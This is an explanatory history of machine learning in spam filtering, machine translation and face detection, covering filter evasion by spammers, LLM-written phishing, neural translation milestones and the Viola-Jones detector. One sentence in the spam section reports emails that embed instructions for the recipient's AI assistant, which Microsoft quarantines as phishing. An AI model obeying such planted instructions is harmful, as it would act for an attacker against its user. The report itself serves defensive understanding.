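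A sender's reputation is useful only if spammers cannot impersonate that sender. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes scores for domains that had passed SPF or DomainKeys, which check whether a message comes from the domain it names. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free mail services. The services tried to block automated sign-ups by asking new users to read distorted text, so the spammers got people to read it for them.

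The labels came from the filter's own classifications and from users who clicked "Report spam" or "Not spam", but many users rarely or never click. If a new scam reaches 1,000 people and 300 report it, a filter that treats unreported inbox mail as wanted will use the other 700 copies as examples of good mail. Good mail wrongly marked as spam is even harder to correct, because many people rarely check their spam folder. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose training messages, along with methods that learn from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Microsoft's Hotmail instead asked volunteers each day to label a message they had received, which also produced labels for mail that nobody would have reported.

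A provider may have millions of training messages and almost as many features. Gmail learned rules using a method that combined logistic regression with aspects of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. Engineers still designed features, but training determined the weight of each one. Hand-written rules remained in use alongside the learned ones.

This method was not a neural network. Taylor and colleagues wanted to be able to explain why the filter had flagged a particular message, which they said a multi-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with hidden units, does not allow. But they also wanted to limit what spammers could learn about the filter. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find misfiled mail, but it would also help spammers with test accounts adjust their messages.

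### Innocent words, misspellings and pictures

A spammer can adjust a message by adding innocent words. A second word as innocent as "tonight" would lower the earlier message's odds of being spam from 5.7 to 0.24, and the probability from 85 to 19 percent.

Retraining can undo this. If users report 40 spam messages that contain "tonight", the word then appears in 40 of 440 spam messages and 35 of 600 wanted ones. Its ratio rises from 0.04 to about 1.6, so it counts slightly against a message. This defeats the trick, but the word also stops helping a friend's dinner invitation get through the filter.

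Misspellings can also backfire on spammers. Hardly anybody writes "V1agra" in ordinary mail, so once the filter has seen a few examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Graham therefore expected filters to keep up with spam. But a spammer can invent new spellings faster than users can report them, and each one starts out as an unknown word. Some spammers also split words with invisible formatting code, so that the reader saw "free" but the filter received meaningless fragments.

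Other spammers put the sales pitch in an image and surrounded it with harmless text. A filter can convert the image to text, but Taylor and colleagues listed this among the useful features that require a lot of computation. They also reported that determined spammers could change the source and content of a campaign every hour, so a filter had to learn quickly from few examples.

Graham hoped that good filters would end spam by making it unprofitable. At $200 per million messages and at most 15 responses per million, each response cost a spammer at least $13. A filter that stopped 95 percent of spam would raise that minimum to about $270. But spammers kept going. According to VentureBeat's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million more spam emails a day*, Google had said by 2019 that it protected Gmail's users from 10 million spam and malicious emails a minute.

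### Neural networks in Gmail

Outsiders have trouble checking such figures because mail is private. Brunton (2013) recounts in *Spam* that researchers who needed a collection of real messages used the internal mail of Enron, the disgraced energy company. For Gmail, the main evidence is Google's own announcements.

When Google announced Gmail's neural network in 2015, it also said that the filter was now better at detecting forged senders and could account for personal preferences, since people differ on which newsletters they want. Google did not describe the network in the announcement or say how much it had helped, so there is no way to tell how much it contributed to Gmail's low error rate.

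Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, announced that Gmail was blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day using TensorFlow, Google's software for building machine learning models, mostly neural networks. Kumaran does not specify what kind of models Gmail built with it. The new models worked alongside the existing models and rules, and caught image-based spam, spam with hidden content, and spam from newly created domains.

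The extra 100 million messages a day were an increase of about 0.7 percent, since Gmail was already blocking 10 million a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. With 1.5 billion people using Gmail each month, the increase came to about one message per person every 15 days. Kumaran also wrote that the new models caught spam from the less than 0.1 percent that had been getting through. This does not fit the other figures. If 14.4 billion messages were 99.9 percent of the total, only about 14 million a day were getting through, far fewer than the extra 100 million blocked. Perhaps the 99.9 percent already included the new models, or the total had grown. Kumaran said that the filter did this without accidentally blocking important mail, but gave no false positive rate.

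Google's next announcement was about misspellings. Many neural text classifiers look up words, or pieces of words, in a fixed vocabulary, which makes "pr1ze" hard to handle. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the characters instead. Its encoder represents up to 16 characters of a word, each by the 24 binary digits of its standard code, for a total of 384 digits. The codes for "prize" and "pr1ze" differ in only three digits. A small neural network then reduces the 384 digits to 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on pairs of versions of the same word, most with random typing errors, so that it learned to give both similar numbers. A spam filter that has learned about "prize" can therefore recognize "pr1ze" the first time it arrives.

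According to Google (2023), the encoder raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent over the baseline, reduced false positives by 19.4 percent, and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83 percent. The announcement does not specify the baseline. Because a detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent, one that rose by 38 percent of its old value must have started at about 72 percent or less. Google had claimed a rate above 99.9 percent for Gmail four years earlier, so the increase cannot describe Gmail as a whole and probably refers to one classifier or to a set of difficult messages. The tests that Bursztein and colleagues published used news, reviews and short commands, not email. The encoder fed its output to a Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT.

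### Machine-written spam

By then spammers could use such networks too. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined malicious messages that the security company Barracuda had detected. Nobody can be certain who or what wrote an email, so the researchers calibrated their tests on messages from before ChatGPT. They estimated that AI now wrote more than 51 percent of spam (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The estimate excludes spam that Barracuda's filters missed.

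According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-generated spam is more formal than human-written spam and contains fewer mistakes, so misspellings have become a less useful clue. Spammers also appear to use AI to produce several wordings and see which works best. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that so much variation makes blocklists less useful, and that 18 percent of the malicious emails identified in 2025 relied on conversation, asking for a reply or a routine business action.

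Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten detectors on phishing, mail whose sender impersonates someone trustworthy to get passwords or money. They scored each detector by the correlation between its classifications and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten did worse on machine-written text. The table shows four of them.

| Detector | Human-written text | Machine-written text |
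|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Part of the explanation may be that AI makes harmless mail more persuasive too. In human-written text, signs of persuasion such as appeals to authority were more common in phishing than in harmless mail, but in machine-written text this difference largely disappeared. The researchers did not retrain the detectors on the new messages, as a mail provider would. Still, *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which rewording by a language model also made phishing harder for Gmail's filter to detect.

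Detectors may not always need retraining on machine-written mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. On 333 machine-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, it scored 91 percent on a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

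A large language model can also filter spam. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25 percent accuracy and no false positives. This is a good result, but the test is too small to compare with Gmail's claimed false positive rate of under 0.05 percent. Even if all 381 emails had been harmless, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent would have had about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of them.

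In 2002 Graham argued that spammers could beat a personal filter only by making their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which would severely constrain them. Language models have loosened that constraint. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers had a program search the web for information about 7,700 participants and write each a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a criminal toolkit that tests messages against spam filters and automatically rewrites those that fail.

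Some senders now also include instructions for the recipient's AI assistant in their emails. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft caught almost 10,000 such emails in four weeks. Microsoft now quarantines them as phishing.

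## Translating text

A translation program has to write a whole sentence, while a spam filter only chooses between two answers. Translation quality is also hard to measure because most sentences have many acceptable translations.

The first widely used translation programs followed hand-written rules. SYSTRAN, which the linguist Peter Toma developed in the 1960s, translated Russian for the US Air Force from 1970 and documents for the European Commission from 1976. To turn "red wine" into French, such a program looks up both words in a dictionary, uses grammar rules to work out that "red" describes "wine", and applies another rule that puts French adjectives after the noun. "Big" needs an exception, because the French word "grand" usually comes before the noun. Linguists added such rules and exceptions for decades. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put SYSTRAN on the web as a free service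 called Babel Fish.

IBM extended its statistical speech techniques to translation in the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) treated a French sentence as a distorted English one and recovered the English with the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition. Their examples came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in English and French.

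### Learning which words match

The parliamentary record pairs whole sentences, but nobody had marked which French word translates which English one. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, showed how a program can work this out, using the expectation-maximization algorithm that IBM had also used for speech. Take three invented pairs:

- red wine / vin rouge
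- red car / voiture rouge
- the wine / le vin

The program starts by giving each English word a probability of 1/4 of producing each of the four French words. For each French word, it then divides a count of one among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. In the first round these are equal, so the count is divided evenly. "Red" gets half a count for "rouge" from the first pair and another half from the second, plus half a count each for "vin" and "voiture". Its counts total 2, so its new probability of producing "rouge" is 1/2, and its probabilities for "vin" and "voiture" are 1/4 each.

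| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" produces "rouge" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| "red" produces "vin" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "car" produces "voiture" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "car" produces "rouge" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

"Car" occurs only once, so after one round "voiture" and "rouge" are still tied as its translation. The second round breaks the tie because "red" is now more strongly linked to "rouge" than to "voiture", so more of the count for "voiture" goes to "car". With further rounds, the correct probabilities approach 1.

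This is the simplest of five IBM models. Later ones also account for word positions and how many French words each English word produces. "Not", for example, usually produces two, "ne" and "pas".

In the 1990 test, the program translated 73 French sentences that used only common words, and the researchers judged 48 percent of the results acceptable. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch. The program also learned that "hear" almost always becomes "bravo" in French, because members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in the text it was trained on.

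### Phrases and Google Translate

Single words are often the wrong unit to translate. The French for "take into account" is "tenir compte de", in which no word means "take". *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes a program that first aligns the words of a sentence with those of its translation, then collects longer matches. It accepts two phrases as a match only if no word in either one aligns with a word outside the other. From "the red wine" and "le vin rouge", it can learn that "red wine" matches "vin rouge", but not that "the red" matches "le vin", because "vin" aligns with "wine".

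To translate a new sentence, the program divides it into known phrases, tries different translations and orders, and keeps the combination with the best total score. The score combines the phrase probabilities, a penalty for moving phrases around, and a language model's estimate of how likely the resulting sentence is. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes how Google built its language models by counting sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text. These models were tables of counts and used no neural network.

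Google was using SYSTRAN's translation software when it launched its own statistical service in April 2006, starting with Arabic and English. By late 2007 it had replaced SYSTRAN for the other languages too. Adding a language now required millions of translated sentences instead of a team of linguists. The United Nations was a convenient source because it publishes documents in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The European Parliament supplied more European languages. These texts are formal, so a program trained on them has few examples of casual conversation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) still lists a version of the UN collection as training data.

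Google usually translated between languages with few documents in common, such as Icelandic and Korean, by going through English. This lost any distinction that English doesn't make. For example, the informal "tú" in a Spanish message to a friend became "you" in English, which could then become the formal "vous" in French.

Phrase-based programs also had trouble with words that belong together but stand far apart. German can put both the negation and the main verb at the end of a long sentence, as in "Ich habe den Schlüssel, den du mir gestern gegeben hast, nicht verloren", which means "I have not lost the key that you gave me yesterday". To limit the number of possible translations they had to search, the programs usually moved phrases only a short distance, and the language model covered only a few words at a time. The translation might therefore leave "not lost" at the end or drop the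 "not". Patterns in the training text caused other errors. In January 2016, The Guardian reported that Google had been translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. Ukrainians had been using the nickname online since Russia annexed Crimea.

### An encoder, a decoder and attention

In 2014, research groups at Google and in Montreal built translators from two recurrent networks, which carry results forward from one step to the next. The first network, the encoder, takes in the source sentence one word at a time. It converts each word into a list of numbers and combines that list with its result so far. After the last word, the result is a single list of numbers that represents the whole sentence.

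The decoder starts from that list and calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program picks a likely one. The decoder then takes the chosen word as an input when it calculates the probabilities for the next one, and continues until the most likely output is a marker for the end of the sentence. In training, backpropagation adjusts the weights of both networks to make each word of the human translation more probable.

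The weakness of this design is that a sentence of 50 words has to fit into the same amount of space as a sentence of five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word, which also reflects the words around it. Before each output word, a small network scores how relevant each source word is at that point. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

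share of a word = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all source words)

The decoder then receives the average of the lists, weighted by these shares. This procedure is called attention. Suppose the decoder is translating "the red wine" and has already produced "le". With invented scores and lists of only two numbers, the next step looks like this:

| Source word | Score | Share | List |
|---|---|---|---|
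| the | 0 | 0.04 | 1, 0 |
| red | 1 | 0.11 | 0, 1 |
| wine | 3 | 0.84 | 2, 2 |

The weighted average is about (1.73, 1.80), which is close to the list for "wine", so "vin" becomes the likely next word. At the following step "red" should get the largest share. Nobody has to label these matches, because training sets the scoring network's weights along with all the others. IBM's programs also had to infer which words match, but they did so by counting before any translation began, while this system matches words as it translates.

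The researchers measured the benefit of attention with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares short word sequences in a translation with those in a human translation. On English to French, the network scored 26.8 with attention and 17.8 without it. A standard phrase-based program did better, with 33.3, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences containing only words in that vocabulary, a version of the network trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based program.

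### Google's test of 2016

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the version used in Google Translate. Its encoder and decoder, linked by attention, had eight layers each. It handled rare words by splitting them into common pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud". Less precise arithmetic and Google's own AI chips made it fast enough for a public service.

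For each of six translation directions, Google took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages compared translations by the old system, the new neural network and a human side by side, rating each from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The last column is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the neural network closed.

| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap closed |
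|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 88% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 59% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarized this as an average reduction in translation errors of 60 percent, although the raters had scored the translations rather than counted errors. They treated the human translations' score as error-free, but raters gave human translations from Chinese only 4.64 out of 6. If errors are instead measured as the shortfall from a perfect 6, the neural network cut them by about a third on average, which is still a large improvement for a single change.

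The paper describes the test material as isolated simple sentences. A rater who sees one sentence can't notice that a name changes its spelling halfway through an article, or that "she" has become "he". Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested a later Microsoft system and found that professional translators preferred human translations more strongly when they judged whole documents rather than single sentences. Google's six translation directions also paired English with only three other languages, all with plenty of training text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that their neural system did far worse than their phrase-based one when training text was scarce. With only about 400,000 words, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4.

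### How users noticed

In September 2016 Google switched all its Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day, to the neural network. In November it began using neural networks to translate French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish to and from English. Google said these languages accounted for more than 35 percent of requests. Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese followed in March 2017, so for several months the kind of model a person used depended on the language.

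Some users in Japan noticed that Google Translate had suddenly improved before Google announced the change there. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), an article in The New York Times Magazine, describes how Jun Rekimoto, a professor at the University of Tokyo, saw people discussing the improvement on social media and stayed up to test it. In one test, Rekimoto translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese and had Google translate it back. A day earlier, the last sentence had begun "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". The new version was "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude", and the missing "the" was the only sign that a machine had translated it. By morning, Google Translate was the top trend on Japanese Twitter.

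The article calls the neural version "the A.I. system" and its predecessor "the old one", although both learned from examples. It reports that the neural system improved translation overnight by roughly as much as the old one had over its lifetime. It illustrates the difference with a long passage back-translated from Japanese, but phrase-based translation did especially badly on Japanese, so the change was less striking for readers of Spanish.

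### The Transformer

A recurrent network has to finish one word before it can start the next, which makes training slow. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer, which can process all the words of a training sentence at once. It also uses attention within a sentence. The network compares every word with every other word, averages their lists of numbers using weights from these comparisons, and repeats this in several layers. Since word order would otherwise make no difference, the network also receives numbers that encode each word's position.

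The researchers built the Transformer for translation and tested it mainly on that task. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier results, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* points out that the "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". OpenAI built its GPT models from only the decoder half of the Transformer and trained them to predict the next word of any text instead of a translation.

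Caswell and Liang (2020) reported in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that the service now also used a Transformer as its encoder but kept a recurrent decoder, which was faster to run. Together with better training data and other changes, this raised BLEU scores by an average of 5 points across more than 100 languages.

### Fluent mistakes

Phrase-based programs often produced visibly broken text when they failed, but a neural decoder usually produces a smooth sentence even when it has little connection to the source. When Koehn and Knowles gave a German sentence meaning "Look around you" to a neural system trained only on translations of the Koran, it produced "Take heed of your own souls." In 2018 the website Motherboard reported that when someone typed "dog" 19 times and set Google to translate from Maori to English, it returned a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the end times.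 A likely explanation is that religious texts make up much of the parallel text in languages like Maori, so the decoder fell back on familiar sentences when the input made no sense.

Patients may act on a mistranslated medical instruction if it sounds plausible. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had native speakers check translations of common hospital instructions in seven languages. Google preserved the meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish and 55 percent in Armenian. Some errors were obvious, such as an Armenian translation that replaced ibuprofen with an anti-tank missile in an instruction about treating pain. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) studied real discharge instructions and judged that 2 percent of the sentences in Spanish and 8 percent of those in Chinese contained errors that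 could cause significant harm.

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank over a mistranslated Facebook post, Haaretz reported. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, which made the mistranslation more believable. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released the man after several hours of questioning. Facebook apologized. It had announced in August that neural networks now produced all its translations. The translation reached the police without any sign of how reliable it was, whereas a bank's check reader sent doubtful amounts to an operator.

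Other errors follow from the statistics of the training text. Turkish uses "o" for both "he" and "she". Google used to translate "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse", because those combinations are more common in English. In December 2018 it began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some short Turkish phrases. *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018) describes the opposite problem with an English sentence about a couple who own two of everything. "His car and her car" became "sa voiture et sa voiture". This is grammatical, because a French possessive agrees with the car rather than its owner, but it no longer shows that one car is his and the other hers. Gender was still a research problem in November 2026, when the program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* included a new test of male defaults in translations from Turkish.

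### Dedicated translators and general language models

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best-known public comparison of translation systems. In 2025 the organizers chose texts that were hard to translate. People marked the errors in translations for 16 language pairs and, for 14 of those pairs, also scored each passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues report that all but one of the outside teams used language models of the kind behind chatbots, usually after further training on translation. SYSTRAN's entry was one of these models. By then, a dedicated translator was therefore more often a specialized language model than a separate kind of program.

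Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, did best, finishing in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The organizers also included three public online translation services without naming them. The table compares Gemini with the best of those services and with the best submitted model that had extra training for translation.

| From English to | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best specialized model | Best online service |
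|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 |

Specialized models can still outperform general ones. Algharb, a fairly small specialized model, came first in Chinese with 88.4, ahead of Gemini at 83.8 and the human translator at 82.1. Model size also affects cost. The organizers paid about $251 to translate the main test set with Gemini, partly because it generated long reasoning first, and $1 to $2 with several small general models.

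Kocmi and colleagues found human translations in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. The organizers note that these translations had not gone through the checks that a published book or a sworn document would get, so the result does not establish that machines translate better than the best professionals. Some scores are also weak evidence of quality. In Maasai, a language of Kenya, the human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and Gemini's 9.8, but the judges barely agreed with one another, and many systems had produced Swahili instead of Maasai.

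The 2025 results also give a reason to distrust automatic scoring. Software ranked the specialized model Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, while human judges ranked it clearly lower overall. Its developers had trained it to get high scores from similar software.

That warning applies to several comparisons from 2026 that used language models as judges. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports scores for the team's own translation model and many others on 20 of the 23 language pairs in that year's WMT test. The two columns come from different scoring methods.

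| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version (specialized) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator (online service) | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model came first by both methods, but it was also one of the two judges in the first, which may have helped it there. The four general models worked through each problem before answering, while Hy-MT3, the specialized model, answered directly. The general models did slightly better than Hy-MT3 by the first method and about the same by the second. Microsoft's service was far behind by both methods, which fits the human judgments of online services in 2025.

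Kim, Park and Kim ranked the 2026 entries with another automatic method in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, had an average rank of 4.6 across 21 language pairs. Two specialized entries, Wayfinder and Lumen, were also consistently near the top. Lumen has 14 billion weights, according to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), so it is probably much smaller than GPT-5.5. Machine translations that people had corrected did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The gap may mean that corrected translations are better, or that scoring software is biased toward text that began as machine translation. Kim, Park and Kim leave that question to human judges.

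### What Google Translate runs on in 2026

Google has been moving its translation service to general language models. In 2024 it used one, PaLM 2, to help add 110 languages, and in December 2025 it began using Gemini for text translation in the United States and India. Ishii (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that by September 2026 Android users in Japan could choose between an "advanced" setting that uses Gemini and a "classic" one. The option had not yet appeared there on the web or on iPhones. Google Translate is again a mixture of systems, as it was in late 2016, and the model used can depend on the country, the device and the user's settings.

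On December 2, 2026, Google began switching its live audio translation feature to Gemini 4 Live Translate. In Google's tests, the translated voice starts after 1.83 seconds instead of 3.20, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). Later in a speech, however, the translation of each word arrives after a longer average delay than with the previous model.

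## Finding faces and objects in photographs

A program that sorts photographs starts from a grid of numbers that record how bright each pixel is. Camera makers began with faces, because most people photograph other people. Face detection finds where the faces in a picture are, without determining whose they are. Verification compares two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks. Identification compares one face with many stored ones to find a name. Cameras could detect faces years before they could name anyone, and the best-known detection method was not a neural network.

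### Light and dark rectangles

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary desktop computer. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a slightly revised version in more detail, and the figures below come from that paper.

The program slides a square window across the picture, repeats this with larger windows, and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. Its features are differences in brightness between neighboring rectangles. The eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. The smallest window, at 24 by 24 pixels, has about 160,000 possible features.

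Adding up the pixels in every rectangle one by one would take too long, so the program makes one pass over the picture and stores, for each pixel, the total brightness of the area above and to the left of it, including the pixel's own row and column. Viola and Jones call the result the integral image. In this invented patch, the second row crosses the eyes and the third crosses the cheeks.

| Brightness | Integral image |
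|---|---|
| 6 7 7 6 | 6 13 20 26 |
| 2 3 3 2 | 8 18 28 36 |
| 7 8 8 7 | 15 33 51 66 |
| 6 5 5 6 | 21 44 67 88 |

Take the rectangle formed by the middle two columns of the second and third rows. The total at its bottom right corner is 51. Subtracting the area above the rectangle, 20, and the area to its left, 15, removes the top left pixel twice, so the program adds its 6 back:

51 − 20 − 15 + 6 = 22

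This matches 3 + 3 + 8 + 8. The same method gives 16 for the cheek half of the rectangle and 6 for the eye half, so the feature's value is 16 − 6 = 10.

A rectangle of 10,000 pixels needs only the same four numbers, so the program can look for larger faces by enlarging its rectangles. Other detectors made a series of smaller copies of the picture, and that step alone took nearly as long as this program's entire search.

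### Choosing features by boosting

Even with this shortcut, 160,000 features are too many to calculate for every window. Viola and Jones chose a small set with AdaBoost, a procedure that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. AdaBoost combines many weak rules into a strong one, and here each weak rule compares one feature with a threshold.

Suppose there are ten training windows, each with an importance of 0.1, and the best single feature gets two of them wrong, for an error of 0.2. AdaBoost multiplies the importance of the eight correct windows by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and then rescales all ten so that they add up to 1. Each correct window now has an importance of 0.0625 and each mistake has 0.25, so the two mistakes make up half the total. The same feature would now have an error of 0.5, no better than chance, so AdaBoost has to pick one that helps with the mistakes in the next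 round.

The finished classifier takes a vote in which a feature's weight depends on its error:

weight = log((1 − error) ÷ error)

A feature with an error of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.39, and one with an error of 0.4 gets 0.41. The window counts as a face if the features that indicate a face have at least half the total weight. In the real detector, the features that AdaBoost chose early had errors of 0.1 to 0.3, and later ones were barely better than guessing.

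### Discarding most windows early

A classifier with 200 features found 95 percent of faces and mistook one window in 14,084 for a face. But the standard test pictures contained about 578,000 windows each, so that rate would produce about 41 false detections per picture. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per picture, and adding features would have made it slower.

Viola and Jones arranged 38 classifiers in a cascade. The first uses only two features. Its threshold is low enough to keep almost every face, but it still discards about half of the windows without one. Windows that pass go to a second classifier with ten features, and then to the later ones. The full cascade has 6,060 features, but it may reject a patch of blank sky after two. On the test pictures, it computed an average of eight features per window.

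A window must pass every stage to count as a face, so the rates multiply. If ten stages each keep 99 percent of faces and wrongly pass 30 percent of everything else, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, of faces and passes 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, of the other windows. Each stage was trained on non-face windows that the earlier stages had wrongly passed. The program could search for these among some 350 million windows without faces. People had marked the 4,916 faces by hand.

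The closest competitor in speed was a neural network by Henry Rowley and colleagues, who shared their software with Viola and Jones for the comparison. The table shows the share of the 507 faces in 130 pictures that each system found for a given total number of false detections.

| False detections | Viola and Jones | Rowley's neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% |
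| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% |

The neural network was more accurate than the cascade when a product could tolerate almost no false detections, and slightly less accurate otherwise. But the cascade was about 15 times faster, which made detection possible on small devices. It processed two frames a second on a handheld computer.

Viola and Jones point out that each classifier has the form of a perceptron, because it adds up weighted votes and applies a threshold. But people designed the rectangular features, and training only selected and weighted them. The detector was a learned system but not a neural network, because it had no hidden units that formed their own features. It became unreliable when a head tilted more than about 15 degrees or turned more than about 45, and it often failed on faces against a bright background or with covered eyes.

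### Face detection in cameras

Nikon's *The New Face of Photography* (2005) announced that new Coolpix cameras could find up to three faces and focus on the nearest. The software came from Identix, which made face recognition for security, according to Photography Blog's *Nikon Face-priority AF Introduced*. Fujifilm followed with a chip that found up to ten faces in as little as 0.05 seconds, as CreativePro's *New FinePix S6000FD Digital Camera Marks Debut of FujiFilm's Face Detection Technology* reported. Digital Imaging Reporter's *A Face Like No Other* adds that FotoNation supplied face detection to Samsung and Pentax. The cameras used the detected faces to set focus and exposure, which helped most with faces in poor light.

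These announcements named suppliers but not algorithms, so they do not show which cameras used the Viola-Jones method. Engineers' accounts are better evidence. In a survey for Microsoft, Zhang and Zhang (2010) wrote that Viola and Jones had made face detection practical in digital cameras and photo software, and that boosting had become the standard approach in real products. Apple's engineers wrote in 2017 that the company's first public face detection software, which its Photos app also used, was based on the Viola-Jones method. Apple replaced it with a deep neural network in 2016. *Detect Faces Efficiently* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same change across the field, as convolutional networks replaced earlier methods for faces with unusual poses, expressions and lighting.

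Cameras could detect faces before they could identify people. In *Camera Cognition* (2012), the Edge AI and Vision Alliance noted that detection was already common in cameras, but welcomed new Canon models as the first it knew of that could recognize particular people.

### Body tracking in Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a sensor that let people control Xbox 360 games by moving their bodies. Kohli and Shotton (2012) recall that an earlier prototype required players to start in a set pose and typically lost track of them after a few frames. Microsoft's researchers wanted software that could find the body from a single frame.

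Kinect's camera measured the distance to each point in the room. In 2011, Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, explained how the software used these distances to assign every pixel on the player to one of 31 body parts. It did this with decision trees, in which each question compares the distances at two points near the pixel:

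difference = distance at (pixel + u ÷ d) − distance at (pixel + v ÷ d)

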